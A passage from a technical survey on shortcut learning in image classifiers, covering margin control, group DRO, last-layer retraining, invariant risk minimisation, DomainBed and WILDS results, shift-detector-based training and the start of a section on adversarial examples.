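The classifier has perfect training accuracy in every row, but it gets new minority images wrong when there are n = 5 exceptions and right when there are 500. Fitting the training data using the bird alone would require a sum of squared weights of 1. Using the background alone requires 0.0625 for the whole majority plus 0.004 for each exception, which totals 0.08 when n is 5 and 2.06 when n is 500.

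In this example, counting each minority image a hundred times in the loss does not help, because it leaves the constraints, and so the maximum-margin solution, unchanged. Discarding majority images until the groups are equal in size does change the solution. The simplification that the majority images are fitted without using noise then no longer applies, and by symmetry the background gets no weight.

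In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) developed this account for overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example. In their analysis the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set, while one that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority. They prove that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with enough noise features and below 1/4 with none. The theorem requires the minority to be at most one example in 2,001, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds.

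Their experiments used realistic proportions. They passed the Waterbirds images through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a linear classifier on those features, with each group counting equally in the loss. Worst-group accuracy was highest, at 73.4%, for a model with 90 features, which could not fit all the training images. Models that fitted every training image had a worst-group accuracy of at most 57.6%, although their average accuracy was higher.

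When the researchers instead cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left less than 5% of the Waterbirds training set, larger models did better on the worst group too. The same was true on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where gender is a shortcut for recognising blond hair. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA set reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the best small network trained on all the portraits.

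### A shortcut that adds no information

It might seem that the problem is simply too many weights, or a core feature too noisy to do the job. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that neither is necessary. In their linear setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the input is

x = [Bz, y, δ]

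The second entry is a core feature that always equals the label. The shortcut z agrees with the label with probability ρ, and B > 1 makes it numerically large. The remaining d − 2 entries, δ, are independent standard normal noise.

They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with B = 10, d = 300 and ρ = 0.9. Although the classifier could have driven the loss to zero with the core feature alone, it reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% accuracy on a test set where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Its test accuracy was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training set.

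Their theorem covers the maximum-margin classifier. Let k be the number of the n training examples on which the shortcut is wrong. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for large enough n, if

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁k log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k)

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does. On new examples where the two disagree, accuracy is then at most 50%. A corollary shows that this can happen with fewer weights than training examples.

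Memorisation still contributes to this result. With 298 noise entries, the classifier can't memorise 1,000 examples, but it can memorise the 100 or so that the shortcut gets wrong. An example's noise has a squared length of about 298, while its overlap with another example's noise is typically about 17, so fitting the weights to one example has little effect on the others. Puli and colleagues remove only the earlier account's requirement that the model be able to memorise every example.

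The corollary applies only when the minority's share of the training set is smaller than a constant times (d/n)/log(3n). If that share stays at 5% and d/n stays fixed while n grows, the condition eventually fails. The theorem is therefore not evidence that ERM would select the background given unlimited data.

It is also debatable whether Waterbirds has a perfect core feature. A person can label the bird without seeing the background, but when Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on the same birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 95.5%. The network sometimes gets the label wrong from the bird alone, so the background can improve its ID predictions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss. Ordinary training may therefore use the background partly because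 it improves predictions and partly because of the maximum-margin bias.

### Keeping the margins equal

A maximum-margin classifier only needs every margin to be at least 1, and some can be much larger. Puli and colleagues suggest requiring equal margins instead. In their setting with fewer weights than examples, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin b must put a weight of b on the core feature and zero on everything else. This is because n examples give n equations in fewer than n unknowns. Those weights solve the equations, and with random noise there is no other solution.

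To push training in that direction, they use losses that fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise again. They call this margin control and test four versions:

- **Damping** replaces the margin m in the usual loss with m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and T is a constant. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- **Stitching** uses the ordinary loss up to a margin u and its mirror image beyond that.
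- **A logarithmic penalty** adds λ log(1 + f(x)²) to the ordinary loss.
- **A squared penalty** adds λf(x)². Other researchers had already proposed it under the name spectral decoupling.

With λ = 0.1, for instance, the loss with the squared penalty is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. Once the background has pushed the majority images past that margin, training on them reduces the background's weight.

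The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over two training runs. Puli and colleagues used the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, either by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for that set, or by accuracy averaged over the classes, which doesn't. Just Train Twice is an older method that trains one network with ERM, then trains a second with more weight on the training images the first got wrong.

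| Method | Waterbirds, group labels for tuning | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels for tuning | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Damping | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| Stitching | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |
| Squared penalty | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |

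Margin control beat ERM in every column without using group labels in training. The comparison with Just Train Twice is less convincing, because Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for that method on Waterbirds, which is 15 points higher than in this table and higher than with any of the four margin-control losses. The equal-margin theorem doesn't apply directly to these networks, because they have more weights than training images. Many solutions therefore give equal margins, and some could use the background.

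On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In the best run, which stopped after 13 passes through the data, the loss was about 0.4 both on examples where the shortcut worked and on those where it failed. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both settings kept the margins from growing, much as their own losses do. If so, ordinary training with better settings can provide part of the gain from margin control, but finding those settings requires group labels.

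### Removing the chance to memorise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the role of memorisation by removing the noise from a similar artificial task, in which the shortcut was right in 90% of training examples and five times as large as the core feature. Without noise that differed from example to example, the classifier first learned the shortcut, then shifted to the core feature to fit the exceptions, and eventually classified new minority examples correctly. With such noise, it memorised the exceptions and never shifted. A theorem for linear classifiers gives the same two outcomes in the limit of large training sets.

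This is consistent with the worked example above, where five minority images are enough to reduce the background's share from 0.92 to 0.05 if the squared length of the noise is 1 instead of 1,000.

The researchers couldn't remove the incidental details from real photographs, so on Waterbirds they looked for signs of memorisation. For each training image, they estimated how much less probability a network would assign to the correct label if it were trained without that image. In a network trained with ERM, these scores were higher for the minority groups than for the majority groups, as the account predicts. But an image could also score high because it is one of few examples of something worth learning, as is the case for the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The scores alone therefore don't prove that the network memorised irrelevant details.

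Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, starts with two auxiliary networks, each trained on half of the data. Each network's predictions on images it hasn't seen show how a classifier that relies on the shortcut treats each image. These predicted probabilities are calibrated, and their logarithms are added to the new network's scores during the main training. Suppose the calibrated probability of the true label is 0.95 for a majority image and 0.05 for a minority one. Before the new network has learned anything, the losses on the two images are 0.05 and 3.0, so learning the shortcut again would reduce the loss only a little, while learning whatever the shortcut misses would reduce it a lot.

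Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1%, compared with 72.6% for ERM, and did not change when the researchers tuned without group labels. However, using the same auxiliary networks to guess the groups and then minimising the loss on the worst guessed group also gave 88.1%. The improvement may therefore come from identifying the images that a shortcut-reliant classifier gets wrong, regardless of how the training objective uses them.

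Bayat and colleagues regard some memorisation as harmless. In a regression task with some wrong target values, a model could learn the true curve, use the noise features only to fit the errors, and still predict well on new data.

### Minimising the largest group loss

If someone has recorded the group of each training image, the objective can use it directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest of the group averages:

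minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Here θ denotes all the network's weights. The objective protects against any change in the group proportions, since no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group.

Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 algorithm keeps a set of group weights q that add up to 1 and changes them gradually. Each step has three parts:

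1. Pick a group g at random and draw a training image from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a small constant, and rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Update the network by gradient descent on that image's loss, with the step multiplied by q_g.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and three have a loss of 0.1 while the fourth has a loss of 2. With η_q = 0.01, after 100 images from each group, the fourth group's weight would grow from 25% to 69% if the losses stayed the same. As the network improves on that group, its loss falls and its weight stops growing. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

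Group DRO has the same weakness as counting minority images more often. If the network can fit every training image, the loss approaches zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to improve in the worst one. The researchers therefore had to prevent a perfect fit, either by multiplying the usual penalty on squared weights by 10,000 or by stopping after one pass through the data.

| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
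|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings for each | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Regularisation (the general name for such restrictions) made ERM much worse on the rare group and group DRO much better. When a network can't fit every training example, ERM fits the 56 waterbirds on land poorly because they hardly affect the average loss. With the usual settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was also 17 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on CelebA.

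The last row includes a correction for small groups, whose training loss is a poor predictor of their test loss. The objective adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images. With C = 2, the value that worked best on the validation set under the strong penalty, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%.

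Sampling the four groups equally often, with the same careful tuning, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%. The maximum-margin argument implies that this sampling should eventually make no difference to a linear classifier, but regularised training stops long before that point. Most of the gain over ERM on Waterbirds therefore came from balancing the groups while preventing a perfect fit, and about three points came from targeting the worst group.

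Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, so the gain can't come from a better classifier overall. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier. If nine out of ten waterbirds are still on water there, ERM will make fewer mistakes.

The method also depends on knowing the right groups, though a rough substitute can work. On CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that there is always some group such that, if the objective omits it, either ERM already minimises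 the worst loss over the remaining groups or some solution that minimises that loss is worse than ERM for the omitted group. They also note that many methods advertised as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained with ERM can recognise birds much better than its predictions on the original images suggest. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on the test-set birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the original images. A network trained with no birds on mismatched backgrounds still reached about 94% on the grey background.

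The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier applied to features from the earlier layers. If those features describe both the bird and the background, the fault may lie only in how the last layer weights them. So the researchers discarded the last layer and trained a new one, with the rest of the network frozen, on validation images with equal numbers from each group.

| Method | Group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
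|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 94.2% | 92.9% |

This is strong evidence against the idea that ERM fails to learn the core feature on Waterbirds. It also makes the linear theory more relevant, since the failure is largely in the linear part of the network. Retraining the last layer on held-out images worked much better than reusing the training images. Memorisation would explain this, because the frozen layers may already make the memorised training images easy to separate.

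The comparison with group DRO is slightly uneven because group DRO used the validation images only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining could train on them. Half of the 1,199 validation birds are on the wrong background, so last-layer retraining had access to about 600 mismatched birds, compared with 240 in the ordinary training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such images should train on them.

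Pretraining is another possible explanation, since a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, doesn't have to learn bird features from Waterbirds. To check this, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on images made of two halves, with a simple digit on top as the shortcut and a harder object below as the core feature. When the shortcut was right in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could still recover the core feature with high accuracy. Pretraining is therefore not essential, at least on images this simple.

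The method also had some success outside Waterbirds. The researchers retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies with altered textures. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, cartoons and sculptures, rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 74.5%. Training a whole network on the same mixture gave almost the same accuracies, 27.6% and 74.6%. But on the artificially corrupted images of ImageNet-C, the fully trained network was five points better.

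A new last layer can use only what the earlier layers pass on. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that selecting features from all the layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

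## Coloured MNIST, invariant risk minimisation and the DomainBed comparison

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need someone to record the spurious feature for at least some images, but developers often know only where each image came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training objective that uses this information instead. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show grass, and 90% of those from another. The link between grass and the label "cow" varies with the country, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. A feature whose relation to the label is constant across several training domains is more likely to keep that relation in a new one. Developers usually pool and shuffle their images before training, which removes the information needed to identify such features.

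### Building Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class task with a known shortcut:

1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with a probability of 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.
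4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape is the core feature. Because of step 2, even a classifier that recognises every digit correctly matches the final label only 75% of the time, in every domain. Colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

A classifier can also use both cues. When they indicate different labels in training, colour is right about 65% of the time (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75), so the best such classifier still predicts the label indicated by colour, but with lower confidence. It makes the same predictions as the colour rule but has a lower loss.

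| Rule | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75%, 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Colour only | 90%, 80% | 10% | 0.42 | 1.72 |
| Both cues | 90%, 80% | 10% | 0.35 | 1.38 |

Because of the label noise, colour carries information about the label that shape lacks. ERM would therefore select a rule that uses both colour and shape even with unlimited data, so memorisation plays no part in this failure. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural.

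### The objective and its penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the classifier into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a last layer w, which turns the features into scores. With Rᵉ for the expected loss in domain e, the objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training domain e, no other last layer has a lower loss on the features Φ than w does

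The sum is the ordinary training loss. The constraint requires a single last layer to be the best one for every domain. A feature that records only colour violates it, because a red digit should get a 90% probability of label 1 in one domain and 80% in the other. A feature that records only shape satisfies it, because the label matches the shape with 75% probability in both domains. A feature that is the same for every image also satisfies the constraint, but the loss term rules it out because such a feature predicts nothing.

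This problem has two levels, since checking a single Φ means solving a separate minimisation in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. They let Φ output the score itself, fixed w at the number 1, and trained the network to

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures how fast the loss in domain e would change if all the scores were scaled up slightly. It is zero when the scores have the best scale for that domain. The constant λ sets how much weight a mismatch in scale gets relative to the loss.

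In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule with 85% confidence is underconfident in one training domain and overconfident in the other, so its derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087. The shape rule with 75% confidence has zero derivatives in both domains. A rule that uses both cues has derivatives of only ±0.058, whose squares add up to 0.0067, and its loss summed over the two domains is 0.42 lower than the shape rule's. The penalty weight λ must therefore exceed about 62 before the shape rule has a lower objective than the combined rule, and training with too small a λ gives a rule close to the ERM solution.

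The accuracies below are averages over ten runs, except for the last row, which follows from the 25% label noise.

| Classifier | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

IRM closed most of the gap between ERM and a network given no colour information, but the network it trained was not fully invariant. The same extreme score still corresponded to different label probabilities in different domains, probably because few training images have such scores.

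Arjovsky and colleagues did not expect IRM to help on every problem. If people label images by looking at them, and do so in the same way in every environment, then p(y|x) is stable and ERM has a good chance of success. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result used to label the patient's X-ray.

### Too few domains

With few training domains, spurious features can combine into one that looks invariant. Suppose background and lighting are both spurious features, each a number with normal noise of standard deviation 1. For cows, background averages 1 and lighting 0.5 in the first domain, and these averages are swapped in the second. For camels, the averages are the negatives of those for cows. The sum of the two features then averages 1.5 for cows in both domains, with the same noise, so the same last layer suits both. Classifying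 by the sign of the sum is right 86% of the time in training, but only 14% of the time in a domain where both features reverse. A third training domain where both features average 1 for cows would have shown that the sum is not invariant.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version for linear models with normally distributed features and unlimited data. IRM finds the best invariant rule if there are more training domains than spurious features, and otherwise relies partly on spurious ones. Coloured MNIST meets this condition because it has two training domains and one spurious feature. A dataset of photographs from three or four sources almost certainly has at least as many spurious features as domains.

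For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that there is a classifier that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant rule on the training domains, but behaves like ERM on domains far enough from them. The objective therefore can't exclude such a classifier, though the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find it.

### A rule that satisfies the penalty

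The penalty is also weaker than the constraint it replaces, because it measures only whether rescaling the scores would lower the loss. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* by reducing Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in testing. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

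A symmetric rule is defined here by the size of its score when the cues agree and its score in the direction of the shape when they conflict. The penalty is zero when these two numbers satisfy one equation for each training domain. The two equations have several solutions.

| Rule | Score when cues agree | Score when cues conflict | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
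| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Lowest training loss with zero penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalised objective selects the last rule, which depends on colour even more than the ERM rule does. Adding domains that differ only in how often colour predicts the label correctly would not help, since their equations are combinations of the first two domains' equations. In this example, relying on colour harms only the rules' confidence, not their accuracy. All three rules follow the shape when shape and colour conflict, so they are 90% accurate in every domain.

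Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very sensitive to sampling. A rule that is exactly invariant across the underlying distributions will usually look slightly non-invariant on finite samples from them, and a large λ penalises that difference heavily.

### Matching the features instead

An older family of methods aims to equalise p(Φ(x)), the distribution of the features, across domains, whereas IRM aims to equalise p(y|Φ(x)), the distribution of the label given the features. In domain-adversarial training (DANN), a second network is trained to predict an image's domain from its features, while the main network learns features that make this prediction fail. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features.

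If the two labels in Coloured MNIST are equally common, half the digits are red in every domain. A feature that records only colour then has the same distribution in every domain, so matching overall feature distributions does not exclude it. Matching the distributions within each class would exclude it, because 90% of the digits labelled 1 are red in one training domain and 80% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that class-by-class matching could solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM does, but point out that it fails if the mix of digits within a class changes between domains.

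Matching features across domains can do harm when class frequencies differ between them. If half the images in one domain belong to a class and 90% in another, a classifier with matched features must predict that class equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain can then be at most 60% accurate in the second, by correctly assigning half the images to the common class and another tenth to the rare one. Arjovsky and colleagues give the limit as 20%, which is too low. Class frequencies differ in this way between wildlife cameras, which record different species in different places.

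### DomainBed and the choice of settings

All these methods have settings that someone must choose before training, such as λ. Accuracy on held-back training images is a poor guide, since on Coloured MNIST it rewards the use of colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and built a test bed called DomainBed that compares three such rules:

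- **Training-domain validation** picks the model that does best on held-back images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains with each training domain missing in turn, picks the settings that do best on the missing domains, and retrains on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the model that does best on held-back images from the test domain. Developers wouldn't have these, so the result serves only as a reference.

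The choice decided the outcome on the Coloured MNIST domain with reversed colours.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Test-domain validation | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM could learn to ignore colour, but selecting the network that did so required access to the test domain. Holding out one of the two training domains for validation couldn't help, because IRM works by comparing training domains and would have had only one left.

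The full comparison covered nine algorithms and seven data sets: Coloured MNIST, a version of MNIST with rotated digits, PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, Office-Home (everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs) and the larger DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain in turn as the test domain. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For the photographic data sets they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and used data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images). The first three columns below use training-domain validation, and the averages cover all seven data sets.

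| Algorithm | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average, training-domain validation | Average, leave-one-domain-out | Average, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7% | 47.2% | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 47.9% | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, domains as groups | 84.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 46.4% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 84.6% | 48.4% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

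No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. ERM beat the best published average on four data sets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that other methods might gain from the same changes.

IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six data sets it averages 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM. That fits the theory, because Coloured MNIST is the only data set in which the relation between image and label changes with the domain. In the others, IRM has little to correct, since a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photo of one. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that IRM is not a general-purpose improvement, but weak evidence about its value against shortcuts, especially if Salaudeen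 and colleagues are right that most such benchmarks are misspecified.

### Comparisons since DomainBed

Newer methods report higher scores, but the ERM baseline also varies between papers. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives PACS averages of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM, the best method in its table. SAGM is 2.6 points above the ERM score in the same table but only 0.7 above the 2020 ERM score, and its margin of error is 1.2 points.

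A method's advantage can also depend on how much of the network is retrained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that outperformed the alternatives tested by at least two points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home when the pretrained layers were frozen. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested on the photographs in PACS, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Freezing the pretrained layers isolates the effect of the objective, as the researchers intended, but the advantage disappeared in their only test with full fine-tuning, which is how people usually train. Because all three methods scored near 95%, that test also left little room for any of them to outperform the others.

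Combining networks has produced more dependable gains. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions or weights of several networks outperforms ERM and generally gives the best results on these benchmarks, but requires training many models (18 in its experiments). Neither kind of averaging requires domain labels.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) states that DomainBed showed earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious and wrote that their result does not refute the earlier work.

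### Camelyon17 and FMoW

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their data sets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label some cartoons for training. The benchmark *WILDS* uses shifts that occur in practice. In Camelyon17, the task is to classify whether a patch of 96 × 96 pixels from a slide of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, with a fourth hospital for validation and a fifth for testing, according to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022).

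FMoW contains satellite images in 62 classes of buildings and land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. Classifiers are trained on images from before 2013 and scored by their accuracy on images from 2016 onwards, in whichever of five world regions they do worst. This combines a domain shift over time with a subpopulation shift, because some regions, such as Africa, have far fewer images.

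With ERM, accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals to 70.3% at the test hospital. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training set included images from the later period, so the difficulty of the later images does not fully explain the low accuracy. The table also includes the wildlife cameras and RxRx1, where the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received, using microscope images from a new batch of experiments. Standard deviations across training runs are in brackets.

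| Data set | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.0 (1.4) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.8 (0.8) |
| Wildlife cameras | 31.0 (1.3) | 15.1 (4.9) | 32.8 (0.1) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (1.1) | 28.4 (0.3) | 23.0 (0.3) |

The special objectives mostly did no better than ERM and sometimes did much worse. The Camelyon17 figures vary too much between runs to be of much use for ranking the methods, but on the last two data sets IRM trails ERM by far more than the variation between runs. Poor model selection is less likely to explain these results than those in DomainBed, because the researchers chose the settings on separate validation domains, such as the fourth hospital.

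A shortage of domains can't easily explain IRM's results either, since the wildlife training set has over 200 cameras and RxRx1 has 33 training batches. But each RxRx1 batch has only one sample per treatment, which is very little data for judging whether a feature indicates the same treatment in every batch. IRM's sensitivity to sampling, the weakness that Kamath and colleagues describe, may be the better explanation.

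*Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) reports a similar pattern on FMoW. In its comparison, ERM had a higher average accuracy than every method except the one the paper proposes.

### Hiding the shift from a detector

IRM and feature matching both need a list of domains, but conditions can also change gradually, as when daylight fades over an afternoon of filming. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) requires only that the training examples stay in the order they were collected. The method searches for features in which a shift detector finds no change of distribution over the sequence.

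The detector takes the examples one at a time, measures how far each example's features are from those of the nearest other example so far, and ranks this distance among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the ranks are evenly spread and unpredictable. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets that the ranks will be uneven. Without a shift, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, so a large capital is evidence of a shift. To detect a change in the link between colour and label, the detector compares only examples with the same label.

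Majumdar replaces the ranking with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can work on it, and trains the network to

minimise (1/T) Σₜ loss(xₜ, yₜ) + λ · (1/T) Σₜ Sₜ

where T is the number of examples and Sₜ is the gambler's capital after example t. In effect this is class-by-class feature matching without domain labels.

The method did about as well as IRM on a version of Coloured MNIST with 2,000 training examples, although only IRM was given the point where the link between colour and label changed. That version is easier than the original. Colour predicts the label correctly in 90% of the first half of the data and 60% of the second, so its average accuracy is 75%, no better than that of shape, and the change between the halves is three times as large as in the original. In a simulation, a robot learned to put a red block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations, which used three slightly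 different colour schemes for the table and bowl. The new method did much better than ERM on an unfamiliar scheme.

The remaining experiment used two input numbers, one of them a shortcut that weakened steadily during training and reversed in testing. The best possible accuracy without the shortcut was 75%, and Majumdar reports nearly reaching it over ten runs. A separate check of the settings, with five runs each, is less encouraging. Four values of λ gave these results:

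| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 57% |
| 500,000 (used in the main experiment) | 70% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 69% | 56% |

The value of λ with the highest training accuracy had one of the lowest test accuracies, and the value with the lowest training accuracy had the highest test accuracy. Anyone choosing λ from the training data would have the same problem as with IRM.

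Majumdar describes several ways the method can fail. The training data may never vary in the way that the test data will. For example, if the tables and bowls vary only in blue and green, features that are sensitive to red still look stable. If the detector is weak, features can pass it while still shifting. And if the core feature becomes more or less common over time, there may be no useful features that look stable, even though an invariant rule exists. The detector's computation also grows with the square of the sequence length, so Majumdar runs it on shorter samples of the data. The experiments include no photographs, so they don't test the method on the data sets where ERM has been so hard to beat.

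## Adversarial training against worst-case changes to each image

Unlike the objectives that compare domains, adversarial training needs only labelled images and the assumption that very small pixel changes don't alter what an image shows. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong label. Adversarial training creates such images throughout training and fits the classifier to them. Its main use is defence against attackers, but a classifier that ignores meaningless changes might also cope better with images from a new source.

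### How small changes add up

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an attacker can use the same calculus that underlies gradient descent to find how the loss responds to each pixel, and so how to adjust the pixels to raise it.

A linear classifier shows why tiny adjustments are enough to change a prediction. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.03, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3. A score of 2, which gives the right label a probability of 88%, becomes −1, which gives it 27%.

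Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, the standard deviation of the change in score is 0.03, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail on adversarial ones.

### The worst case as a training objective

Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that any permitted change could cause:

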